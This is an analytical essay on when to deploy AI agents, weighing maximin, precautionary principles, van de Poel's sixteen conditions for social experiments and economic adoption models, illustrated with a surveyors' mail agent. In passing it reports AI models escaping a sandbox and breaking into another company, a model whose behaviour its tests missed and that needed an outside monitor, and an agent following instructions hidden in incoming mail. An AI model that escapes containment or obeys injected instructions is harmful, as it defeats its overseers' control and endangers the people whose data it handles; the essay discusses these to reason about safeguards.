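In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when people should focus on the worst case. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

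Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

A mail agent that can open confidential valuations may meet all four conditions, if the surveyors can do without the hours it would save. An agent that sorts old newsletters fails the third, because it can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

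A medical agent is a harder case. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent that spots dangerous drug combinations. The invented numbers below measure the benefit or harm to patients compared with waiting.

| Option | The agent is sound | The agent has a serious flaw | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the agent | +100 | −60 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under maximin, the hospital should wait, since zero is better than −60. A rival rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Waiting carries a regret of 100 if the agent is sound, while using the agent carries a regret of 60 if it is not, so under this rule the hospital should use it. Gardiner's conditions also count against maximin here, because the hospital cares a great deal about improving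 on the zero outcome, which is the present situation, where patients are already dying from bad drug combinations.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, identifies two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people do this because they can't assign precise probabilities, and they should become less pessimistic if a trial reliably shows a low failure rate. Others would give extra weight to the worst outcome even if they knew its probability, so the same trial might not change their minds. Two partners in the surveying firm could therefore agree on all the evidence about the agent and still disagree about using it.

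*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for one central rule. It uses examples from navigation, where people follow several precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps a general principle but adjusts it to each case by specifying a harm, how much evidence of the harm is enough, and a precaution. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportional, meaning that the same version of the principle must not also advise against it, and that nobody should choose a costly precaution when a cheaper one would meet the same safety target.

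Suppose the surveyors want no client file to reach a stranger, and they count any credible route to a leak as enough evidence. Replacing the agent with a temporary worker who can open every file would fail the first test, because the worker could leak files too. Blocking the agent's access to client files would pass, and the surveyors would lose less by it than by giving up the agent, so Steel's principle recommends it. For everyday agents, then, a careful version of the precautionary principle will often lead to tighter limits. The argument for keeping an agent switched off is strongest when no such limit can be trusted to hold.

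### When the first error is final

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot handle threats to humanity's survival by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn. The philosopher Toby Ord added in *The Precipice* (2020) that a civilization that still exists has, by definition, never suffered such a catastrophe, so it can't base its precautions on past examples.

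A good record is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each trial of a very powerful agent has a one in 100 chance of ending in an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of completing 50 trials without one would still be about 61 percent, but the chance of at least one in 100 trials would be about 63 percent. Popper and Lindblom assumed that people could go back after a bad step, which they couldn't do after such a catastrophe.

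*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) makes a related argument for pausing AI development now. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He says the number is imprecise and reflects several basic disagreements that he doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. The estimate should therefore count for less than a measured failure rate would, but his expectation that the answers will come too late doesn't depend on it.

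Defenders of iterative deployment reply that smaller failures will come first and teach people what to fix. The break-in at Hugging Face may have been one such failure. But a warning helps only if people agree on what it means, and observers drew opposite lessons from ChatGPT's release. Even if smaller failures come first, developers have to stop before one they can't recover from.

The argument covers agents that people might be unable to stop or correct, and agents that could help someone make a weapon capable of killing on an enormous scale. It applies to training and internal testing as well as release, because a model can escape before it is released. It doesn't cover the surveyors' mail agent. That agent might leak a file and ruin a client, perhaps permanently, but other people would survive to learn from it. A fault shared by a million copies of the agent would be much worse, though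 society could still recover.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) draws a similar line between the AI of the time, which the company wanted to spread widely with little extra regulation, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is hard to know when a system is approaching that line. OpenAI's tests missed some of the ways its own long-running model behaved.

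### A limit on autonomy

A limit on what an agent may do by itself would be easier to check than a limit on how intelligent it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which they wrote at Hugging Face more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company. The table applies their five-level scale of autonomy to the surveyors' office.

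| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The program displays the model's summary of a message |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | The model sends a message to "invoices" or "other" |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | The model chooses the name to search for in the client list |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | The mail agent |
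| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | An agent writes its own program to export the mailbox |

At the first four levels, people decide which functions exist and can block a dangerous one, but at the top level the agent can create functions its developers never considered. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing products and research, considered values such as privacy, safety and efficiency one by one, and concluded that risk rises as users hand over control. They also found that greater autonomy has benefits, particularly in helpfulness and efficiency, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify the danger. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the scale is more useful for describing who controls what than for predicting accidents.

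"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy in two conflicting ways. Its scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding assistants. Elsewhere, it defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would make a coding assistant confined to a sandbox acceptable. The second definition is more practical, but it depends on the sandbox containing the agent, and OpenAI's sandbox failed to do so in July.

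The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The example supports having a person check before an irreversible act. It is less relevant to a mail agent, which takes many small actions and would be little use if someone had to approve each one.

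Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, go further than Nageswaran, who would lift the restraint given good evidence. They want a permanent ban on fully autonomous systems, which they define as systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight, because they hold that some of their arguments will always apply. No evidence could lift such a ban, so they are defending human control itself as well as asking developers for proof. Some researchers would avoid the problem by building capable AI that is not an agent, which a later section examines.

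### If others go ahead

A common objection to restraint is that if one developer waits, others who don't will take its place. The world then faces the same danger, and the most careful developer has lost its influence over what happens.

This objection is weak in the surveyors' case. Keeping the agent away from confidential files protects their clients whatever other firms do, even if the surveyors lose some business to faster competitors.

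The objection that rivals will go ahead anyway has more force where one developer's mistake could harm everyone. Even then, restraint can reduce the total danger. Suppose two companies each run a project with a separate one percent chance of catastrophe. If one of them stops, the combined chance falls from almost two percent to one percent. The objection succeeds only if the rival would respond by taking more risk, or would have caused the same catastrophe anyway. If every company accepts the objection, they all go ahead with something that each might have preferred to delay, so it is a better argument for common rules than for going ahead.

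Governments also raise this objection, but about countries instead of companies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies that a country's gain from AI depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that deploys agents first could fall behind if it spends the following years repairing the damage. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose economic model is discussed later, give a different reason for slower adoption: people may learn of the dangers simply as time passes.

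On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on AI's abilities, which laboratories would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI wrote that passing each limit "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as Nageswaran wants, but the limits would apply to the most capable models and would not affect a supplier of ordinary mail agents.

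OpenAI wants the same limits to apply to every laboratory, because a careful one could otherwise fall behind its rivals. In a passage of the proposal that Constantin quotes, OpenAI says its own halt in September came "at a real competitive cost". Although it wants to limit competition, OpenAI also says in the proposal that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power.

Altman and Brockman suggest a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models do. The education technology writer Stephen Downes was therefore too harsh in reading the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a checker, each laboratory would judge its own safeguards,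 and one that distrusted its rivals would still have the same reason to go ahead.

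## The case for experimenting under ethical conditions

People who would release agents early and people who would hold them back both allow trials. OpenAI gives some models to only a few users, and drug companies, whose long trials Nageswaran holds up as an example, give a new medicine to volunteers before anyone knows it is safe. A third view builds on this agreement and holds that people may try out an agent whose effects they can't predict if they run the trial as an experiment and accept the duties experimenters have toward their subjects.

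In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger called engineering a form of social experimentation, because engineers can't fully predict what a new product will do once the public has it. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, an open textbook, argues that new technologies should face strict ethical controls, as medical experiments on people do, because they can affect people at least as much. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) contrasts a new cancer drug, which would need about a decade of trials, with the iPhone, which Apple launched in 2007 with no comparable scrutiny.

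Martin and Schinzinger relied mainly on informed consent. Where engineers can't identify everyone affected, Martin and Schinzinger would accept widely published information and the consent of a group that represents the rest. Van de Poel thinks this fails for experimental technology, because nobody can publish information about harms that nobody has thought of, and requiring consent from every affected person gives each of them a veto. He therefore looked for a broader basis than consent.

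### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel began with three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments; the Declaration of Helsinki, which guides doctors; and the Common Rule, a United States regulation. He labeled each article (for the Common Rule, only the criteria for approving a study) with the principles behind it, using four from bioethics: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), respect for autonomy (let people make their own decisions) and justice (share burdens and benefits fairly, and protect the vulnerable). Almost every duty fitted at least one principle. The exceptions concerned who must uphold a duty, so he added a label for responsibility.

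The good fit is only weak evidence that the four principles are complete, because he chose them in advance and they are broad enough to cover most rules about research. He then restated each duty for technologies whose harms may be unknown, which was more useful.

Van de Poel changed some duties from the medical codes very little, such as the Nuremberg rule that experimenters must first try other ways of learning, but he had to rewrite others. A doctor can refuse to run a trial likely to kill or disable someone, but nobody can promise to avoid an unknown harm, so he asks for containment. The medical codes require qualified experimenters. A new technology usually has no single experimenter, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities. He replaces both individual consent and ethics committee review with approval by a democratically legitimate body.

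The table lists all sixteen conditions. The last column shows how well the surveyors' office met each one in its first week, when the manager had written a paragraph of instructions, given the agent access to the whole mailbox and returned to other work.

| Principle | Condition | The mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable way to learn remains | Fails |
| | 2. Somebody monitors the effects and protects privacy | Fails |
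| | 3. People can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to | Cannot be judged |
| | 4. People contain the risks as far as is reasonable | Fails |
| | 5. People scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | Fails |
| | 6. The set-up stays flexible and avoids lock-in | Met so far |
| | 7. The experiment leaves resilience intact | Met so far |
| Beneficence | 8. Social benefits are reasonable to expect | Met |
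| | 9. Everyone knows who is responsible for what | Fails |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The subjects know about the experiment | Fails |
| | 11. A democratically legitimate body has approved it | Cannot be judged |
| | 12. The subjects can influence how it runs | Fails |
| | 13. The subjects can withdraw | Fails |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit especially | Cannot be judged |
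| | 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Cannot be judged |
| | 16. People can reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it | Cannot be judged |

The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register a study in a public database and publish its results. Van de Poel left out these two duties, which matter a good deal for AI agents. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that researchers publicly register their plans before a randomized trial of an AI system, and notes that AI conferences don't require this.

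### Learning while limiting harm

The surveyors fail the first condition because they skipped some easy ways to learn. They could have asked the supplier about known faults, or run the agent on a copy of last year's mail with sending switched off. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025), which discusses research that deliberately exposes people to a social problem, similarly suggests using computer models before any real-world trial. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that simulations are usually less detailed than the world. Van de Poel asks people to exhaust only the *reasonable* alternatives, so the surveyors need not keep simulating indefinitely.

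Once the agent handles real mail, somebody has to read the sent folder and the agent's log. That person will also see clients' private letters, so the office should choose someone who already handles them. The surveyors can stop the agent in seconds, but they may not want to after it has saved them a month of filing. A rule written beforehand would help, such as switching the agent off if a single client file reaches a stranger.

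Deliberate scaling combines Popper's small steps with a plan for what to learn from each step. Suppose the agent first handles 300 messages about invoices and sends none to the wrong person. If those messages are typical, the office can be 95 percent confident that the agent misdirects fewer than about one invoice message in 100. After 3,000 messages without an error, that limit falls to about one in 1,000. The office still knows little about how the agent would treat a confidential valuation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a successful trial supports only "a bounded claim about an intervention, outcome, and setting". Each new type of mail should therefore start with its own small trial.

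Changing an agent can make it harder to learn about it. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, points out that if people redesign a system in the middle of an experiment, it is no longer clear what they have learned or what it applies to. If the supplier replaces the model after 2,000 invoice messages, the office can't add the next 1,000 to the same count. The office should still accept an urgent repair, but it then has to restart the count. If the supplier updates the agent every few weeks, a small office may never finish the experiment.

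Van de Poel took the condition about lock-in from Collingridge and the one about resilience from Wildavsky. Containment protects mainly against harms that people expect, so he also wants society to keep its ability to cope with unexpected ones. The surveyors meet both conditions in the first week without trying, because the clerk still knows the clients and the filing rules. Once she moves to other duties, the surveyors will no longer meet either condition.

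The office could fix most of its failures in a day or two. It could start with invoices, name someone authorized to stop the agent, tell clients about the agent, and give them an address that only people read. It could check whether its insurance would compensate a client for a leak. It couldn't obtain democratic approval on its own, though one could argue that privacy laws passed by an elected parliament already give a general permission. For an ordinary agent, the conditions mostly change how the surveyors should run the trial and seldom forbid it.

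### Expected benefits without a ratio

The medical codes require the benefits of a study to outweigh its risks. Van de Poel drops this requirement because comparing them takes fairly accurate knowledge of both, which people lack when a technology is experimental. He requires only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits.

Van de Poel argues that exposing people to an experimental technology is acceptable only if some good may come of it, because such a technology always carries a possibility of unknown harm. He is replying to the objection that even this condition is too strict, and that companies should be free to sell anything that harms nobody. The condition would already be a large change from current practice. As Philosophical Disquisitions notes, companies mostly decide whether to launch a product by asking whether it will make money, and leave any problems to the courts.

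But an agent that saves a few minutes of filing and one that catches dangerous drug combinations both meet the condition of a reasonable prospect of benefit, and the condition gives no way to decide how much more risk the second may carry. Van de Poel limits the harm separately by asking people to contain risks "as far as reasonably possible". Yet anyone deciding how much containment is reasonable will probably consider what the agent is good for, and so will still weigh benefit against risk, though less openly.

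His reason for dropping the ratio also applies only where figures are missing, as with leaks. The surveyors have figures for misfiled messages, so they can and should compare benefits with risks there.

### Equipoise

Another test in medical ethics for whether a trial may begin is equipoise, which means uncertainty about which of several treatments is better. If a doctor already knows that treatment A works better than B, it seems wrong to assign some patients to B at random.

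*Equipoise* (London, 2020) traces the idea to the law professor Charles Fried, who in 1974 required each doctor to be evenly balanced between the treatments. The rule proved unworkable because doctors are rarely perfectly undecided, and the first results would give them a preference long before a trial could settle which treatment is better. The rule also permits a trial most readily when good evidence already shows that two treatments are equal, which leaves little to learn.

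In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that the uncertainty needed to justify a trial is that of the medical profession as a whole. A trial may begin if informed experts disagree, even if each has a firm opinion. Without a trial, some patients would get treatment A and others treatment B anyway, depending on their doctor, and nobody would learn which was better. London extends this beyond medicine. When a study affects people's basic interests, meaning the abilities and freedoms they need to lead a life of their own, each participant must receive an option that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that person.

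The test works well for the hospital agent that spots dangerous drug combinations. Pharmacists and doctors can judge whether patients would be better off with it, and they may well disagree. The mail agent is a poor fit for the test, because no profession has established how to judge one and the people who know most about it work for its supplier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers lack common standards and a shared vocabulary even for randomized trials of AI, and proposes 33 initial guidelines.

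A lack of experts should not count as disagreement among them. If it did, the least understood agents would qualify for a trial most easily. London allows a trial when all the experts consider the question unsettled, but they must also judge that neither option is inferior to any other available one, which requires some evidence.

The surveyors could still ask a records manager and a security specialist whether a particular client would be any worse off if the agent handled her file instead of the clerk. The hours the office saves don't count, since equipoise concerns the person exposed to the risk. Both experts would probably see no difference for a newsletter subscription, but they might both prefer the clerk for a confidential valuation, in which case the office could not appeal to equipoise. London lets volunteers accept some extra risk for useful research, but the surveyors' clients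 have not volunteered.

### Research outside the laboratory

*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) applies the same four principles to a narrower practice, deliberate research on language models in real settings, and leaves aside whether every product launch is an experiment. Mollen argues that this research is necessary because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, mostly check abilities that testers already know about. Benchmarks also can't reproduce the institution where people will use a model. When the British education department tested whether ChatGPT could summarize and compare training plans, it could learn how the system performed in its officials' own work. Live research can also show what rules staff need and what side effects appear.

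Mollen thinks this need is greater for language models than for most technologies, because their inner workings are hard to understand and larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked. Mollen acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether those abilities appear suddenly, but the argument requires only that they be unpredictable. The examples show that live research can teach people things, but not how often it finds what a laboratory would have missed. Its results can also go out of date quickly. In a 2023 study that Mollen cites, researchers sent fraudulent emails to 112 Harvard students, and the ones people had written were far more successful than the AI-generated ones. That result may not hold for the models of 2026.

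The existing rules for research on people are poorly suited to experiments with AI agents. They focus on individual participants and the period of the study, but an AI system can affect a whole community and continue to do so after the researchers leave. The rules also bind universities much more than companies, so in a joint project the university researchers may be able to let the company do the part that an ethics committee would question.

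A university's involvement doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to try to change people's opinions on a Reddit forum. The forum prohibited undisclosed automation, and some of the AI-written comments claimed professional credentials or experience of trauma. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the international debate that followed. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, argues that rules based on individual consent can miss harm to a community, such as a forum whose members no longer know whether they are talking to people. The Zurich project would have failed van de Poel's conditions on informing people and letting them withdraw.

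Companies test their products on far more people with less oversight. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". She doubts that regulators can confine this experiment to a sandbox, because developers are already building the technology into applications that people can hardly avoid.

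Mollen also doubts that the lessons of live research will always improve the model. A customer usually pays for access to a model and can't change it. If the surveyors find that their agent follows instructions hidden in incoming mail, they can report the fault and switch the agent off, but only the supplier can retrain it. Mollen adds that even developers can't fix a language model after a single failure as easily as they could redesign a toaster. OpenAI did repair its long-running model, which partly answers this objection, but it relied on a monitor outside the model as well as on retraining.

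Mollen suggests both regulation and better ethical training for developers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires real-world tests of high-risk systems outside official sandboxes to have informed consent, protection for vulnerable people and a registered plan that sets out who is responsible for what. The surveyors' mail agent would probably not count as high-risk. Training is cheaper than regulation and may encourage developers to do more than the minimum, but it doesn't protect people from developers who ignore it.

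In a doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen goes further and argues that researchers can't uphold some familiar rules in real settings without severely altering the research, including the right to withdraw, which van de Poel keeps. In the case of the mail agent, both seem partly right. If a client objects, the office can divert that client's mail before the agent sees it and continue the trial. But it can't offer the same choice to a neighbor mentioned in a client's letter, because it doesn't know who she is until somebody has read the letter.

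### Who decides, and who can stop it

Some bioethicists have proposed eight principles for clinical research that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Van de Poel, by contrast, treats each of his sixteen conditions only as a prima facie duty, one that binds people unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. He offers the list as a basis for argument and warns against treating it as a checklist. This leaves open which conditions are essential, a criticism made in Philosophical Disquisitions.

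Monitoring and the ability to stop seem the most essential conditions. A trial is justified because people will learn from it and correct their mistakes, and an office that isn't monitoring the agent, or can't stop it, does neither. Most other conditions matter more or less depending on what the agent can do. Weak containment, for example, is a minor problem if the agent only sorts newsletters but a serious one if it can open valuations.

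Meeting all sixteen conditions would not settle whether people should use the technology, either. The philosopher Martin Peterson criticizes three possible reasons for van de Poel's approach in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017). He had earlier objected that the approach replaces the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable, and van de Poel replied in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). An agent that reads employees' mail for signs of disloyalty might pass a careful trial with volunteers and work perfectly, and people could still have good reason to ban it. But when the surveyors don't yet know what their agent will do, they can judge a proposed trial more easily than the product, because they can see whether there are backups and who is watching.

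Kroes raises a more practical difficulty. In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter stands outside the system under study and can start or stop it. A new technology works only together with its operators, customers, companies and laws. The people involved act for their own reasons, and nobody stands outside the system. Even someone who can stop the experiment may be unable to restore what was there before, and sometimes the experiment destroys the means of control, as in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

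An office can easily stop its own experiment by switching off its agent, and a supplier can do so by suspending its service. Stopping is much harder once agents are widely used. If thousands of offices use agents from a dozen suppliers, and the agents answer one another's mail, no single company can end the experiment. Van de Poel calls for clear responsibilities, which are missing here, but somebody would need the authority to assign them. A regulator could require every supplier to keep a remote off switch and name the official who may order its use.

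A strict reading of the conditions would forbid nearly every digital product launch, since elected bodies hardly ever approve one in advance. A loose reading would forbid very little, because a supplier could decide for itself that it had contained the risks as far as was reasonable. Medicine reduces this problem by having an independent committee review each study. Van de Poel replaced that committee with democratic approval, and the mail agent has neither. According to a chapter summary of Peterson's engineering ethics textbook, from Oxford University Press, no institution has formally tested the idea of treating technologies as ongoing experiments. There is therefore little evidence on how strictly an institution would apply the conditions.

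One workable arrangement would match the review to the possible harm. An outside reviewer could examine the supplier's tests once on behalf of all its customers, and each office would then have to limit access, watch the results and inform its clients. For an agent that might cause a catastrophe, the same conditions support holding back. Nobody could reverse the harm or compensate the victims, so safety would depend entirely on containment. OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment in July 2026, so a developer that wants to test a more dangerous model would first have to show that its barriers are better.

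## What decision models say about learning by use and learning by waiting

Van de Poel stopped comparing benefits with risks because people seldom have the figures for an experimental technology. Economists who study AI instead assume figures for the benefit, the damage and the chance of damage, and work out when people should adopt the technology. Their models show which assumptions lead one economist to favor adopting AI sooner and others later, though they can't predict what the surveyors' agent will do.

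The same invented numbers can illustrate most of the models. Suppose an agent handling all of the office's mail saves work worth $1,000 every six months. If it has a hidden fault, it also does a total of $4,000 of damage to the office and its clients in that time, for a net loss of $3,000. The decision-maker is what economists call a social planner, an imaginary person who counts everyone's gains and losses equally and cares only about the average result.

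### Why free evidence helps

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers expected utility. The person choosing can still pick the option they would have picked without the evidence, and they will switch only if the evidence gives another option higher expected utility. The evidence may still mislead them in a particular case.

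Suppose the agent has a 30 percent chance of being faulty. Using it for six months would lose $200 on average ($1,000 minus 30 percent of $4,000), so without evidence the planner leaves it off and gets nothing. A free, perfect test would let the planner use the agent only if it is sound and gain $700 on average. A free test that caught the fault half the time would still be worth $250.

Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free and that gathering it leaves every choice open. Reading the supplier's test reports nearly meets these conditions, but a live trial doesn't. Six months with the agent would cost $200 on average before anyone learned anything, and the office might be unable to go back afterwards.

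### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions that people can't take back, such as developing wild land. Leaving a valley wild lets people decide later whether to build there. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible option too often.

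Suppose the chance of a fault is 20 percent, the surveyors could never remove the agent once they had adopted it, and the planner counts money in the second six-month period at 90 percent of its value. Adopting now gains an average of $200 in the first period and $180 in the second, or $380 in all. Now suppose laboratory tests during the first period would have a 50 percent chance of revealing a fault if there is one. Waiting for the tests and adopting only if they find nothing gains an average of $450. Waiting gives up $200 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of $270 in the second.

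The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the test results that arrive in the meantime. Without them, waiting would be worth only $180, because the planner would face the same decision six months later with no new information. The case for delay therefore depends on whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology.

### Gans's model of learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes that they can't. His model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that the technology is harmful and multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ. In the example, b is 1 and d is 4 (in thousands of dollars), and δ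 is 0.9.

The planner chooses what share x of the technology to adopt in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the planner has probability x of discovering this, so an office that gives a faulty agent 40 percent of its mail has a 40 percent chance of discovering the fault. If the planner discovers nothing, its belief that the technology is harmful falls from μ to μ(1−x)/(μ(1−x) + 1−μ). For example, a belief of 30 percent falls to about 18 percent after a trial on half the mail shows no sign of harm.

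When the office can remove the agent, the planner can adopt it fully, learn for certain in the first period whether it is harmful, and keep it only if it is safe. The first period brings b − μd on average, and the option to keep a safe agent adds an expected δ(1−μ)b. The sum is positive if μ is below (1+δ)b/(d+δb), or about 39 percent in the example. Without learning, the limit would be b/d, or 25 percent. Between these limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the agent is safe. At 30 percent, the expected loss is $200, but the information is worth $630.

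The conference draft of January 2024 has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61 percent. That can't be right, because at 50 percent the office would expect to lose $1,000 in the first period and recover only $450. The draft's own proof gives d + δb.

If the office can't remove the agent, full adoption reveals a fault when it is too late to do anything about it. Partial adoption is more useful, because the planner can still keep the agent away from the rest of the mail. Three things can happen in the second period:

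- The agent is safe, and full adoption brings b.
- The agent is harmful but nobody has noticed, with probability μ(1−x). The planner extends it to all the mail and loses d − b.
- The agent is harmful and somebody has noticed, with probability μx. The office loses d − b only on the share x that it can't undo.

Adding these to the first-period result and finding the share with the highest total gives x = 1/2 + (b−μd)/(2δμ(d−b)). Full adoption is best when μ is below b/((1+δ)d−δb), or about 15 percent. When μ is 20 percent, the best share is 69 percent of the mail, and when μ is 25 percent, it is exactly half. At about 29 percent, the best share drops from about 41 percent to zero, because above that point the whole plan loses money on average.

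Gans's draft gives a different formula for the best share, but the formula doesn't follow from the total it is meant to maximize. The draft puts the upper limit for partial adoption at 33 percent. Up to that limit, expanding after an uneventful first period would be worthwhile, but the draft omits the comparison with never starting, which is better from 29 percent upward. At 32 percent, the plan would lose about $150 on average.

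These corrections change the argument's limits but not its direction. The abstract of the version Gans published in 2025 under the same title also concludes that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. A summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, "Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence", goes further and describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". That is too strong where adoption is irreversible. At 20 percent, a planner who expected to learn nothing would give the agent all the mail, while one who expected to learn from use would hold back almost a third of it.

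### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommend gradual adoption. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With probability μ, the new technology will lead to a disaster at an unknown date, with an average arrival rate of λ per year. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and may be unable to switch back.

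The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the probability μ that a disaster will eventually happen falls at a rate of λμ(1−μ) per year. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent per year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

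The formula has no term for how many sectors have adopted the technology, so μ falls just as quickly if nobody uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning".

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. As confidence in the new technology and its advantage over the old one grow, sectors should switch one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, a disaster costs a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years, and by the model's formula no sector should switch for the first 18.

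If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes even longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. But if the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

These decades are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the starting figure of 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting in the early years. A hospital whose agent would catch dangerous drug combinations from the first day would lose much more by waiting.

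The assumption that learning doesn't depend on adoption matters more. In a 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman wrote that they made it "mostly for simplicity". In the published version they drop "mostly" and defend the assumption as not unreasonable, because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That defense suggests that narrow use is enough for learning, but their formula lets people learn even when nobody uses the technology. If somebody had to use it before anyone could notice its misuses, people would learn nothing in the first 18 years of their example. The planner would then have a reason to let a low-damage sector start early. Acemoglu and Lensman accept something like this in their conclusion, where they write that early adoption may help people learn and could justify experiments in a few sectors, but may also increase the risk.

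### The same agent under four sets of assumptions

Gans includes learning by waiting in his two-period model by giving the laboratory a fixed chance, λ, of discovering harm in the first period if it exists, regardless of the level of adoption. The results below are for the mail agent when λ is 50 percent.

| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Full adoption now is best if the chance of harm is below | Above that |
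|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 39 percent | Leave the agent off |
| By use | No | 15 percent | Adopt part of it now, up to 29 percent, then leave it off |
| By waiting | Yes | 25 percent | Wait, and up to 40 percent adopt later if tests find no harm |
| By waiting | No | 19 percent | Wait, and up to 40 percent adopt later if tests find no harm |

The limits for learning by waiting come from comparing adoption now with adoption after one period of tests. If the office can remove the agent, using it now doesn't affect what anyone learns or does later, so the limit is b/d. If the office can't remove it, the planner should wait when the expected saving from waiting, δμλ(d−b), exceeds the immediate gain from adoption, b − μd, so the limit is b/(d+δλ(d−b)).

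Suppose two planners agree that the agent has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, that it would do $4,000 of damage if harmful, and that the office could remove it. They differ only in that the first thinks people learn about the agent by using it, while the second thinks they learn by waiting. The first should adopt it for all the mail today, and the second should leave it off until the tests are done. If adoption were irreversible and the chance of harm were 20 percent, the first would give the agent 69 percent of the mail and the second would give it none.

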